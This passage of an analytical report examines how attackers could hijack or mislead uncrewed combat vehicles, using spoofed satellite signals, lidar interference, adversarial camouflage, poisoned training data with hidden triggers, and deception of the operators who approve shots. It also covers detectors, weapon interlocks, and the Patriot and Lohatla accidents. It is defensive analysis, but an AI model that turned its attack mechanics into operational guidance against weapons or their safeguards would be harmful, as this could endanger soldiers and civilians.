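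Kaasen and colleagues built a detector from the traffic they recorded during their attacks on the THeMIS. They labelled about 317,000 data packets as malicious and 18,000 as harmless, trained a simple classifier on 70 per cent of them and tested it on the rest. It missed fewer than 1 per cent of the malicious packets and wrongly flagged about 5 per cent of the harmless ones.

They expect more realistic traffic to weaken this result considerably. Their attacks produced floods of similar packets, some of which may have ended up in both the training and test data, making the test easier. The team also trained a second type of detector on harmless traffic alone, so it needs no examples of attacks in advance. It flags packets that take an unusual path, and it reached 99 per cent accuracy on the same limited data.

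### Why most alarms could be false

The Norwegian data contained about 18 malicious packets for every harmless one. On a real vehicle nearly all messages would be genuine, and this changes what an alarm means even if the detector works exactly as well. The share of alarms that are real is

(d × m) / (d × m + f × g)

where d is the detection rate, m the number of malicious messages, f the false-alarm rate and g the number of genuine messages. With a detection rate of 99 per cent, the results are:

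| Genuine messages | Malicious messages | False-alarm rate | False alarms | True alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18,000 | 317,000 | 5% | 900 | 313,830 | 99.7% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 5% | 5,000 | 990 | 17%, about one in six |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 2% | 2,000 | 990 | 33%, about one in three |
| 100,000 | 10 | 5% | 5,000 | about 10 | 0.2%, about one in 500 |

In the first row, which uses the Norwegian mix of traffic, almost every alarm is real. In the second row, where about one message in a hundred is malicious, five out of six alarms are false. For even half of those alarms to be real, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 per cent.

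If the parts of a vehicle exchanged 500 messages a second, they would send 100,000 in less than three and a half minutes. At that rate, the detector in the second row would raise about 25 false alarms every second, too many for an operator to check individually.

One remedy for false alarms is to react only after several alarms in a row. If false alarms occurred independently at a rate of 5 per cent, the chance of five in a row would be 0.05⁵, or about one in three million. Five consecutive malicious messages would still all trigger the alarm 95 per cent of the time. In practice, false alarms probably come in clusters, because an unusual but genuine manoeuvre can produce many odd messages at once. The rule would also miss an attack that needs only one or two messages.

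### Responding without an operator

A vehicle that has lost its control link cannot ask an expert to check an alarm. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposes software agents that would run on military vehicles and fight malicious software themselves. A NATO research group developed the design. An agent would monitor the computers it protects, plan a response, carry it out and learn from the result. It could delete or quarantine software, but only on the computer where it runs and within rules of engagement.

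The group illustrates this with an invented attack. Malware spreads from an infected maintenance computer to the system that controls the vehicle, then scans the network. An agent there detects the scan and alerts the agents on the other computers. The malware alters a file on the battle management system, but by the time it targets the radio, the agent protecting the radio is blocking all changes. The agents then isolate their systems and start recovery.

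This is a thought experiment, and the group knew of no existing agent with such abilities. Kott and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might "break" the computer it is meant to protect. They argue that armies have to weigh this risk against the death and destruction an enemy could cause if the agent did nothing.

The NATO agent's design also conflicts with isolation. seL4 lets engineers give each program as little authority as possible, but the agent must be able to influence every computer it protects, including those in the sensors and actuators. Outside controllers must also be able to redirect it and update its software. An attacker who took over such an agent would be well placed to hijack the vehicle. A separate agent on each computer would avoid a single point of failure but make coordination more complex.

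The Norwegian researchers have tried a much simpler responder on a real THeMIS (Madsen, Grov and colleagues, 2024, *Exploring reinforcement learning for incident response in autonomous military vehicles*). The software learned by trial and error which actions gained the most points. A simulated attacker switched the brakes, generator or high-voltage system on or off at random, and the software could switch a part back or do nothing. It gained points while the vehicle was driving and for reaching the destination. It lost points while the vehicle stood still, and ten points whenever it interfered with a vehicle that was driving normally.

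In a simple simulation, the trained software did better than random choices, but its runs still averaged about 1,590 to 1,760 steps, depending on the version and the number of parts under attack. Runs were limited to 1,800 steps, and an undisturbed drive would presumably have needed only 800.

The team then tested the software on the vehicle for two days, spending the first mainly on debugging. The software switched the parts back, but the THeMIS kept lurching between acceleration and braking. Madsen and colleagues did not measure whether the vehicle completed its mission.

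The experiment shows that software trained in a simulation can operate the controls of a real military robot, but not that it can defend the robot. The team assumed that something else had already detected each attack correctly. With a detector as prone to false alarms as the one in the table's second row, most of the software's interventions would be mistakes. Switching the brakes back also does not remove the attacker, who can apply them again.

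### Can an attacker set off the response on purpose?

An attacker can deliberately trigger a vehicle's protective responses, at least the simple ones. False messages triggered the Norwegian vehicle's emergency stop, which is a safety function. More elaborate responses could have the same weakness. If a vehicle cuts off its own radio whenever it detects an intrusion, an attacker only needs to be detected to cut it off. Locking the weapon may be the safest reaction for people nearby, but it would also let an attacker disarm the vehicle.

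An enemy with a captured vehicle could try different attacks on it to learn which ones set off the alarm and which ones it misses. Madsen and colleagues mention that a Moscow think tank, the Center for Analysis of Strategies and Technologies, offered a reward for capturing a THeMIS and delivering it to the Russian military.

Designers can reduce the damage by reserving risky responses for strong evidence. Ignoring one suspicious message usually does little harm, so a vehicle could do that automatically. Shutting down its driving computer could leave it stranded under fire, so it might do that only if two independent signs agreed, such as the network monitor flagging the drive commands and the motion sensors showing the vehicle leaving its planned route.

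Kaasen and colleagues expect choosing the right response to be the hardest part of their project. Their options include ignoring certain messages, switching off a part and aborting the mission. Doing nothing is also an option, and would often be the right one if most alarms are false.

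## Could an attacker mislead the vehicle's sensors and recognition software?

An attacker can mislead an uncrewed combat vehicle without entering any of its computers. False satellite signals, a patterned cover or an inflatable tank can change what the sensors measure, and the vehicle's software then acts on misleading data. Isolating the onboard components or monitoring their messages does little to help, because every message really does come from the vehicle's own components. The attacker misdirects the vehicle rather than hijacking it, but that may be enough to make it drive into a ditch or pass a hidden gun without noticing it.

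### False positions

A satellite navigation (GNSS) receiver, such as a GPS unit, calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. Those signals are so faint at ground level that a nearby transmitter can imitate them. Leading a vehicle to a particular place is harder, because the attacker often needs to know its location, route and destination, according to *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026). A drone overhead can show an enemy where an uncrewed tank is, but not where it is heading. Without knowing the route, an attacker could probably still push the vehicle off course, but not to a chosen place.

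The usual defence is to compare the satellite position with the vehicle's own movement. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes systems that predict this movement from speed, steering and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and turning. A vehicle driving at 20 km/h covers about 56 metres in ten seconds. If the satellite position jumps 300 metres in that time, something is wrong with the signal.

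Slow changes are harder to catch. Small errors in the motion estimate add up, so the software has to tolerate some disagreement with the satellite position, which it often uses to correct the estimate. Suppose it makes this correction every second and raises an alarm only when the two positions are at least 3 metres apart. A false satellite position that shifts by half a metre a second would never trigger the alarm, but after two minutes the vehicle would be 60 metres from where its computer places it.

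A second motion estimate that doesn't use satellite corrections would expose this. The vehicle covers 667 metres in those two minutes, so a 1 per cent error would be less than 7 metres, and a 60-metre gap would stand out. But the second estimate becomes less reliable the longer the vehicle drives.

Combining sensors does not guarantee safety either. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2026) reports that Shen and colleagues showed an attacker can mislead even production-grade software that combines several positioning sensors. Other researchers have checked satellite positions against mobile networks, Wi-Fi or secure roadside equipment, but a vehicle near a front line can't rely on any of these. A camera is more useful there. If the satellite signal implies a left turn while the camera shows the vehicle going straight, the software can flag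 the signal as suspect, even if the false track is smooth.

Vehicles that can drive without satellite navigation, such as RACER's, avoid the problem when steering around obstacles, but they still have to reach a place on a map. One way to keep track of position is to match the surroundings to a stored map using lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance by timing reflected pulses. An attacker can interfere with this method too.

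### Interference with lidar and cameras

*SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports a test on a ground robot that located itself by lidar. False laser returns shifted its estimated position by several metres with every positioning method the researchers used. Their equipment could follow moving targets up to 50 metres away, but it could falsify only 8 to 10 of the scanner's 32 layers. An error of several metres could take a vehicle out of a cleared lane through a minefield, though it may not matter in an open field.

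Other attacks make objects vanish from the lidar picture or add objects that do not exist. In *PhantomLiDAR* (2024), electromagnetic interference hid a car from the lidar of another car moving at less than 10 km/h. The attack worked more than 80 per cent of the time, but only within 4 metres. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes using mirrors to mislead a car's lidar, in tests at low speed and in clear, dry weather. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of such attacks, explains that a moving vehicle is harder to deceive because the false signal has to follow its movement.

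These distances are a serious obstacle for an enemy. Someone who can get within 4 metres of an armed robot can usually damage it in simpler ways. Mirrors and other objects that work without an operator are the more plausible threat because nobody has to stay near them.

Cameras can register light that people cannot see. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) used such light to make recognition software misread traffic signs in ways they chose, with equipment that cost less than $50. Their results provide little evidence about vehicles that drive off-road, where there are no signs to read.

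*Beyond Crash* (2026) is more relevant to a vehicle on a mission. It describes how one vehicle's appearance can lead a camera-driven car behind it off its planned route through a long series of driving decisions. The researchers call this hijacking, though they only misdirect the car. Their physical test used a small model car.

Like RACER's software, the off-road system in *TravSUITE* (2026) predicts terrain that its sensors miss and takes fewer risks where its predictions are uncertain. In outdoor tests, this combination cut navigation errors by 80 per cent and raised speed by 5 per cent, but the tests did not include an attacker. Such caution might limit the harm from a confusing sensor reading, but a vehicle that slows down whenever its surroundings look odd is also easier to stall.

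### How a network recognises a tank

Recognising a target is usually the job of a neural network, a long series of simple calculations with many adjustable numbers called weights. Developers show the network thousands of labelled images and adjust the weights until its answers match the labels. For a new image, it calculates a score s for each category and turns the scores into proportions:

pᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ)

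Suppose the scores are 4 for a tank, 2.5 for a truck and 1 for a car. The formula gives 79 per cent for the tank, 18 for the truck and 4 for the car. If something in the image lowers the tank's score to 2, the percentages become 33, 55 and 12, and the network labels the object a truck. Many object-detection programs also calculate a confidence that any object is present and discard detections below a set threshold, so a tank that falls below it disappears from the operator's screen.

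The network learns whatever features separate the categories in its training images, which may include paint and markings as well as shape. An attacker can exploit this with an adversarial pattern, a design calculated to shift the scores the network gives each category. The pattern may look like meaningless coloured blotches to a person. To calculate it, the attacker normally needs a copy of the network or a similar one.

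How much the attacker has to know is disputed. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, an older study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, tested attacks on a small network that classified 73 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly. With full knowledge of the network, the researchers reduced this to 8 per cent. Without knowing its design or training images, they still reduced it to 18 per cent, not far above the 10 per cent expected from guessing among ten categories. However, they altered small digital pictures directly, and an attacker cannot alter a physical tank that way.

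### Patterns on real vehicles

In the most useful recent outdoor test, Woo and Lee (2026) put printed patterns on or around three cars and filmed them from about 40 metres above a street and 60 metres above a car park (*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*). They knew everything about the detector, which was an older type. Across both sites, the patterns reduced its confidence to between 20 and 75 per cent of normal.

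The simulation was a poor guide to which pattern would work best outdoors:

| Position of the pattern | Confidence left in simulation | Confidence left in the street |
|---|---|---|
| On the car's roof | 27% | 20–34% |
| On the ground around the car | 14% | 43–75% |

The two columns use slightly different averages, but that can't explain such a large difference for the ground pattern. Whether the detector misses a car also depends on its confidence threshold. If it is normally 90 per cent confident and ignores anything below 50 per cent, a pattern that cuts its confidence to a quarter of the normal level hides the car, but one that cuts it to three quarters does not.

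Woo and Lee credit the calculated design for most of the effect, but their simulation suggests that simply covering the roof also had a large effect. The calculated roof pattern cut the detector's mean average precision (an overall accuracy score, where 100 per cent is perfect) from 56 per cent to 6, while a random pattern cut it to 20. Simulated rain, fog, snow and changes of light lowered it from 56 to 34 without any pattern.

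Much of the remaining evidence comes from scale models and computer images. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors* (2026), camouflage hid an 18-centimetre model car in every physical test image, but there were so few images that the researchers considered the standard accuracy score unreliable. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) covers a simulated car, seen from every side and at elevations from 0 to 60 degrees, and 1:24 scale model cars. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) presents military-style camouflage patterns but explicitly does not claim physical stealth. An army would also be limited to designs it can paint, and *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024) reports that those work less well than unrestricted ones.

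There seems to be no published field trial of such a pattern on a tank or against off-road driving software.

Attacks have been less successful against finished products. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published methods of hiding traffic signs from cars on four models from leading brands, without knowing how the cars' software worked. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6 per cent. On these cars, 28 of 30 combinations of method, sign and car had no effect, although attacks on one function of one car succeeded every time.

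One reason is that the cars remember. Once the software has recognised a sign, it keeps the result until the car has passed it. If the software has n chances to recognise a sign and the pattern defeats it with probability p each time, then

- hiding the sign succeeds with probability pⁿ
- making a false sign appear succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the software has ten independent chances to recognise a sign, a pattern that hides the sign 90 per cent of the time will hide it throughout only 35 per cent of approaches, while a false sign that works 10 per cent of the time will be accepted at least once on 65 per cent. Successive images resemble one another, so the real gap would be smaller. If military software keeps targets in memory in the same way, hiding a tank from it would be hard, but a decoy would have to work only once.

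### Decoys, disguise and striped trucks

Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, studied how a port might recognise uncrewed explosive boats among ordinary traffic. In digital tests, printed patterns hid a boat from the camera software in up to 29 per cent of attempts, and less often when the attacker knew less about the software. The patterns did not make a hostile boat look harmless in any of the 420 configurations tested. Physical disguise can do that without any knowledge of the software, and deception in war rarely requires calculated patterns. The Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, have attacked ships with converted fishing boats that carried dummies as crew.

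Russia has used similarly simple methods. Its forces have painted outlines of aircraft on the ground to draw strikes, and satellite images from 2023 showed car tyres on the wings of its bombers. More recently, Russian trucks have appeared with black-and-white zebra stripes and swirls. Experts think these are meant to confuse the recognition software in Ukrainian drones, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI*, citing Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas said such paint makes trucks look different from the images used to train the software.

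Nobody has published data on whether the stripes work. Human drone operators can see them, and a spokesperson for Brave1, Ukraine's state-backed defence technology platform, said that a person always authorises a strike. Developers can also retrain the software on pictures of striped trucks, but Russia can then change the paint again.

Decoys and disguise were common long before neural networks, and jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation are now common enough around war zones that airline pilots have to deal with them. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, does state on its page for *SABER*, a programme that will have a red team attack military AI, that adversarial attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings". But it is referring to techniques that exploit the weaknesses of machine learning, such as calculated patterns and poisoned data, which researchers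 have mostly tried in simulations or uncluttered surroundings.

The older methods look like the greater danger to an uncrewed tank in the next few years. Zhang and colleagues concluded that patterns designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, because cheaper and more effective ways to hide usually exist. Alexander Schwegmann, a German camouflage researcher, calls adversarial effects "quite fragile in the real world" in Saab's *Why camouflage designers can't ignore AI*. Saab sells camouflage, so it has an interest in the subject but little reason to play down the new patterns.

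Neither judgement is a reason to ignore the problem. Zhang and colleagues studied hiding but not decoys. They also assumed that people would check every detection, whereas a vehicle under supervised autonomy may brake or turn before anyone looks. DARPA itself describes the risks as "largely unknown" rather than small. Successful attacks would also be hard to count, because the software would have no record of a truck it failed to notice.

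### Errors planted in training

An attacker who can change the training images can plant an error before the vehicle is built, a method called data poisoning. One form reduces the network's overall accuracy, which the developers may notice. A hidden trigger, or backdoor, is harder to find. The attacker adds a small mark to some training images of tanks and labels those tanks as civilian cars. The network then learns to recognise ordinary tanks correctly but to classify tanks with the mark as cars.

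Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal this. If none of the test images contains the mark, a developer could check the network on 10,000 new images, find excellent accuracy and approve it. An enemy could later put the mark on a real tank. The attacker needs access to the training images, their labels or the supplier who trained the network, but no contact with the vehicle.

There is little public evidence on military images. For *AutoDetect* (2025), researchers collected 1,456 online images of tanks, military trucks and civilian cars and included poisoned examples in their tests. They looked for the poisoning with an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild normal images and tends to make larger errors on unusual ones. They acknowledge that their collection is small and that the vehicles fill more of the picture than is realistic. An enemy could begin an attack by publishing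 poisoned pictures online, where they might be gathered into a collection like this one.

Frequent retraining makes it harder to keep tampered images out of the training data. Retraining is the natural response when a pattern such as zebra stripes fools the recognition software. But a unit that updates that software within a day, as RACER's developers say they can with driving software, has little time to check where each image came from or who labelled it.

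### What the defences cost

Some defences look for suspicious patterns in a camera image and blank them out before the recognition software runs. *PAD* (2024) describes one such program and reports that it reduced the success of printed patterns to 2.27 per cent on a public set of photographs. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared defences using 540 photographs of 30 patterns, taken under five levels of light, from 3, 6 and 9 metres away and from angles across a half-circle. Two programs, LGS and NAPGuard, removed the printed pattern. PAD had done well on digital images but fell behind many others in this test, partly because it mistook people for patterns.

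On an armed vehicle, software that mistakenly blanks out a person could do more harm than the attack, because the vehicle would not detect someone standing in its path and its operator might not see them either.

Developers could also train several networks on separate portions of the data, use one and keep the others in reserve in case an enemy steals the first. Zhang and colleagues found that this generally does more harm than good, because each network learns from fewer images and is both less accurate and easier to attack. They were more optimistic about repairs after an attack, since developers can write an update in days to weeks and send it to the vehicles within hours. But the time needed to notice the attack varies widely and depends partly on luck.

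Checking one sensor against another is the most promising defence, but it raises false alarms. Reifschneider's system compares the type of boat that the camera reports with the boat's movement on radar, which paint cannot change. In simulated direct attacks at 15 to 20 knots, it flagged 94 to 95 per cent of boats posing as pleasure craft, compared with 12 per cent for a check of speed alone. With both checks in use, 4.9 per cent of harmless approaches raised a false alarm, and the rate for pleasure boats was 12.3 per cent. An attacker who turns towards the target late can still cut the warning time to about a minute.

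The tests used recorded ship-transponder tracks instead of real radar, and the idea may work less well on land. Tanks and trucks often travel the same roads at similar speeds, and a parked decoy has no movement to check. A thermal camera is more promising on land. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) explains that researchers have also misled thermal recognition, mostly of pedestrians, but that the effect often fades when the person moves or the camera angle changes.

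Designers also have to decide what happens when two sensors disagree. Suppose an attacker can mislead the camera in 30 per cent of attempts and the thermal camera in 10 per cent, whether to hide a real vehicle or to present a false one. If the sensors fail independently, the rule for combining them matters a great deal:

| Rule | Real vehicle goes unnoticed | False vehicle gets through |
|---|---|---|
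| Report it if either sensor detects it | 3% | 37% |
| Report it only if both sensors detect it | 37% | 3% |

A vehicle can use different rules for detecting obstacles and identifying targets. Stopping for anything that might be a person is safer, but it lets an enemy halt the vehicle with false obstacles. Requiring stronger evidence before treating something as a target is safer for people nearby, but it makes hiding easier.

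The calculation no longer holds if one trick misleads both sensors. A decoy with the right shape and a heater inside looks like a tank to both an ordinary camera and a thermal one, so requiring both to agree would give no extra protection.

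## Could an attacker make the weapon fire, or fire at the wrong target?

An attacker could do either. To make the weapon fire without approval, the attacker has to defeat the safeguards around the firing circuit, and engineers can isolate those safeguards from the vehicle's main computer. To make it fire at the wrong target, the attacker may only need to show the operator a false image, because the operator who approves the shot usually sees the target through the vehicle's own cameras.

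### From detection to firing

Take an uncrewed tank whose software searches for targets and whose operator has to approve every shot. Between the first sighting and the shot, somebody or something has to answer seven questions:

| Step | Question | Who or what decides | What a false input could cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Is anything there? | Software | The vehicle overlooks a real threat or reports one that does not exist |
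| Tracking | Where is it, and where is it going? | Software | The gun follows the wrong object or points at the wrong place |
| Classification | What kind of object is it? | Software, sometimes checked by the operator | A civilian truck appears on the screen as a tank |
| Identification | Whose is it? | Operator, with maps and reports of friendly positions | A friendly vehicle counts as hostile |
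| Authorisation | May the vehicle attack it? | Operator, sometimes a commander | A sincere approval for the wrong target |
| Arming | Is the weapon live? | Operator's command, subject to interlocks | The weapon becomes live too early |
| Firing | Shoot now? | Operator's command, carried out by fire control | A shot that nobody approved, or a shot at a different place |

Each step uses the previous step's result without checking it, so an early error can pass through all the later ones. Classification and identification are easy to confuse. Software that correctly classifies a tank as a T-72 has not identified whose it is, because both Russia and Ukraine use T-72s.

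Fire control keeps tracking the target after the operator approves the shot, because the target may move before the gun fires. An attacker who altered the track during that time could make the gun fire at something else, even if the operator had approved the right target.

### Locks on the weapon

The most detailed public advice on preventing unintended shots is the US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021). It is guidance, so a programme can depart from it if it records an engineering reason and the responsible authority accepts the risk. The guide deals mainly with accidents, but its list of hazards includes jamming and hostile takeover.

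The simplest safeguard is a separate arming circuit. A weapon with an electrical trigger needs current to fire, and the Department recommends cutting that current off until somebody intends to shoot, so that a short circuit or a false firing order cannot set the weapon off. The Department cites a defensive weapon that could fire at a false radar image because nobody had isolated its power. It also advises soldiers to load and energise weapons as late as possible.

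Arming and firing should each require a separate message that identifies the particular weapon, and the messages should arrive in the right order. Each message should require a separate action by the controller, and the two should not both originate on the vehicle that fires. This last rule matters most when a component is compromised. If the interlock itself checks the arming message's authentication tag, using its own key, an attacker who controls the main computer cannot forge that message but could still block a genuine one and leave the vehicle unable to shoot.

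The rule has a weakness, because the Department allows the "controller" to be software. A program that sends both messages in sequence protects against a stray signal, but an attacker who takes over that program can send both. A captured control station raises the same problem, since whoever holds it can also send both messages. An army could require the messages to come from two different stations, but then the vehicle couldn't fire if either station lost contact.

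Some interlocks rely on physical forces. An artillery fuze, for example, typically stays unarmed until the launch has both accelerated and spun the shell, and software can't reproduce those forces on a shell still in its rack. The Department refers designers to the US military standards for fuzes (MIL-STD-1316F), rocket-motor ignition (MIL-STD-1901A) and hand-placed munitions (MIL-STD-1911A), and says that AI should not be able to bypass the safety features they require. These devices protect people near the weapon, but they don't protect people at the target, because a shell fired normally at the wrong target still arms.

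The Department recommends defining firing zones, which restrict where a weapon may point or fire, and enforcing them with hard stops, soft stops or both. A hard stop is a piece of metal that blocks the turret, and a soft stop is a limit in the software. An attacker cannot remove a hard stop by radio, but on a vehicle the stop only limits how far the turret turns relative to the hull. Someone who controls the steering can still move the gun by turning the whole vehicle.

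A zone drawn on a map stays fixed when the hull turns, but the interlock needs the vehicle's position and heading to apply it. At 1,500 metres, a heading error of two degrees moves the point of impact by about 52 metres. If the attacker has falsified the heading that the navigation system gives the interlock, the interlock can allow a shot outside the zone.

Limits on time and ammunition reduce the damage when another safeguard fails. The Department suggests that important commands expire after a set time and that target data carry a time stamp, so that an old approval does not release a new shot. A mechanism that feeds a fixed number of rounds for each approval would stop a single false order from emptying the magazine. This limit has to be enforced outside the main computer, or an attacker could raise it. But a crew that needs a long burst to stop an attack would have to approve it several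 times.

### Does a human approver make hijacking harmless?

At Fort Knox, DARPA's adviser stressed that the vehicles would not fire until a person told them to. If that is always true, a hijacker can drive a vehicle but not kill anyone with its gun. This argument depends on two conditions, and an attacker can target either.

The weapon must be unable to fire without the operator's approval message. If fire control accepts the word "approved" from any computer on the internal network, a compromised component can send it without involving the operator. The locks described above must prevent this, because the operator's approval is only as secure as the circuit that enforces it.

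The person approving a shot must also see what is really there. The operator at Fort Knox received a cropped image from the robot's camera, without the wider surroundings that might have helped in judging where the object was. An attacker in control of the onboard computer could deceive even a careful operator without faking an image, by showing a genuine photograph of an enemy tank with the position of a friendly vehicle. The operator's approval would be sincere, with a valid key and a correct authentication tag, so it would open every interlock that requires it.

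The Department of Defense gives examples of what secure control should prevent. In one, an attacker compromises an uncrewed boat's video to give a ship's crew false information about threats. The attacker misleads the crew without hijacking the boat, but the crew could still fire at the wrong target.

Requiring approval for every shot still limits the damage, because one forged picture yields only one shot. The operator may then become suspicious if the next target looks wrong or a friendly unit reports that it is under fire. An attacker who had bypassed approval altogether could keep firing until the ammunition ran out.

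This benefit shrinks when one approval covers many shots. The Department of Defense prefers human control of firing, but it also allows software to give consent under criteria that an operator has set or checked beforehand. In one of its examples, launching the system can count as authorisation to fire. The operator may then have approved a list of targets or an area before the sensors had produced any image, and everything afterwards depends on the vehicle's own data. The Department is stricter about attacks on people, and requires an operator to make the final decision on each target that software recommends.

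An approver who knows something the controller does not is harder to deceive. The Department describes a case in which a controller asks permission to fire on friendly troops and a commander, who has correctly identified them, refuses. A second person who looks at the same forged image adds much less protection. Video from a separate drone over a separate link would be a real check, and Ukrainian operators already rely on drones to see around their robots. If the enemy jams the drone's link, however, the operator has to choose between holding fire and trusting the vehicle.

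No published experiment seems to have measured how often operators approve forged target images from a ground vehicle. The closest evidence comes from air defence, where crews have acted on false information that no attacker had planted.

### Patriot, 2003: a false track and a misunderstood order

Patriot is an American air-defence system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes its two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot from the late 1970s and studied its accidents for the Army.

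Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to FlightGlobal (2004). They destroyed a British Tornado on 22 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot.

The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The aircraft also failed to identify itself as friendly, which US Central Command blamed on a faulty transponder. Its investigators concluded that the system's crew had fired in what they believed was self-defence and within the rules, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report.

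As a safeguard, commanders then had crews keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could stay in automatic mode but not fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April the system displayed a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that he only wanted to prepare, but the units under him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile searched for its target with its own seeker and found the F/A-18.

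A person gave the decisive order without knowing that it amounted to permission to fire. The extra interlock worked until he lifted it because of the false track. Interference caused that track by accident, but an enemy who could create one deliberately would not have needed access to the launcher.

Patriot performed well against real missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles and judged eight successful and the ninth probably so. Adding the two friendly aircraft makes two of eleven engagements friendly fire, which matches the U.S. Army Research Laboratory's figure of 18 per cent. But the coalition flew some 41,000 sorties during those 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. With so many friendly aircraft in view of up to 60 Patriot units, even a very low error rate was likely to kill someone.

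The board found that the electronic identification of friendly aircraft had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises. Operators had learned to trust the software, and some batteries had only weak contact with their headquarters. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their skills for keeping track of aircraft had weakened. The board cautioned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

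It recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Hawley is less hopeful that this will help, because people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then intervening correctly within moments. The Army's air-defence commander described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In Hawley's view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic. The Army later taught crews to question the system's classifications, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short.

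Stricter approval also made it harder for crews to defend themselves. After the second shootdown, Patriot crews needed the Air Force's permission to fire, even in self-defence, and a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask. An uncrewed tank hunting another tank would usually have more time. Its turret for shooting down drones might not, so that is the weapon an army will be most tempted to let software fire without human approval.

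### South Africa, 2007: a gun that swung round

On 12 October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun at Lohatla, a South African Army training centre, shot soldiers in an accident that involved no enemy and no mistaken target. It stood at the right-hand end of a row of eight guns, 20 metres apart, that were firing at ground targets. The gun jammed and technicians repaired it. When its crew resumed firing, it swung left and shot along the row, killing nine soldiers and injuring 15, according to the defence minister's statement to parliament (Lekota (2007), in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*).

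Accounts of the burst differ. The published text of the statement gives 15 to 20 shots in under a second. Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reports the same number in an eighth of a second. That is hardly plausible, because it would mean at least 120 shots a second from one barrel. Engelbrecht's *Software acquitted* (2008) gives eight shells in two seconds. On any of these figures, a person with an abort button could have done little.

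The gun had a safeguard against pointing the wrong way, but it was not active. Lekota explained that in "electric" mode a computer keeps the barrels within set boundaries. That day the guns were in manual mode, in which the crew aims the barrels and then clamps them in place.

A military board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure. The connection between the lever that selects hand operation and the gearbox that turns the gun had broken (Semono 2008, in *Lekota*). Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa. The board recommended a redesign and new acceptance tests.

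The board and the police ruled out negligence and a software fault. Richard Young, who ran a defence technology company, disputed the finding on negligence. He told Engelbrecht the evidence suggested that nobody had fitted the end-stops, which would have stopped the gun from turning outside its arc and cut its power. Pieter Groenewald, an opposition politician, asked why the gun's static safety pins had not held it, according to Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*. Sowetan's *Doubts over weapons safety* (2007) reports that the soldiers' union said the finding confirmed its concern about the age and maintenance of the guns.

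Young and the board may both be right about the mechanics. A broken connection can explain why the gun swung, and missing end-stops would explain why nothing stopped it. It is still unclear whether the end-stops were missing, because the army did not publish its full report. A spokesman had called full publication unlikely (Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008)), and Groenewald was still demanding the report's release under a later minister.

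For an uncrewed vehicle, the choice of mode is the most worrying part of the accident. If a firing zone exists in only one mode, an attacker who can switch modes can bypass it. The Department of Defense advises designers to prevent dangerous combinations of modes. A hard stop would be safer still, because it works in every mode.

### Three safeguards that fail together

Adding safeguards seems to make a wrong shot almost impossible. As an illustration, suppose that an uncrewed tank has an arming interlock, a firing zone and a human approver, and that each fails to stop a wrong shot once in 1,000 demands. A demand is an occasion on which the safeguard has to work. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail on the same demand is

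0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000000001, or one in a billion

Now suppose that 5 per cent of failures come from a cause that defeats all three at once, such as a wrong position or a power fault. This is a common-cause failure, and its chance is

0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005, or one in 20,000

The chance that all three safeguards fail independently on the same demand is so small that it hardly changes the total. In a fleet that met ten such demands a day, all three would fail together about once every five and a half years, instead of about once every 270,000 years if their failures were always independent.

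A fourth safeguard, which also fails once in 1,000 demands, helps only if the shared cause does not affect it:

| Failures with a shared cause | Three safeguards | Fourth safeguard, same shared cause | Fourth safeguard, unaffected by it |
|---|---|---|---|
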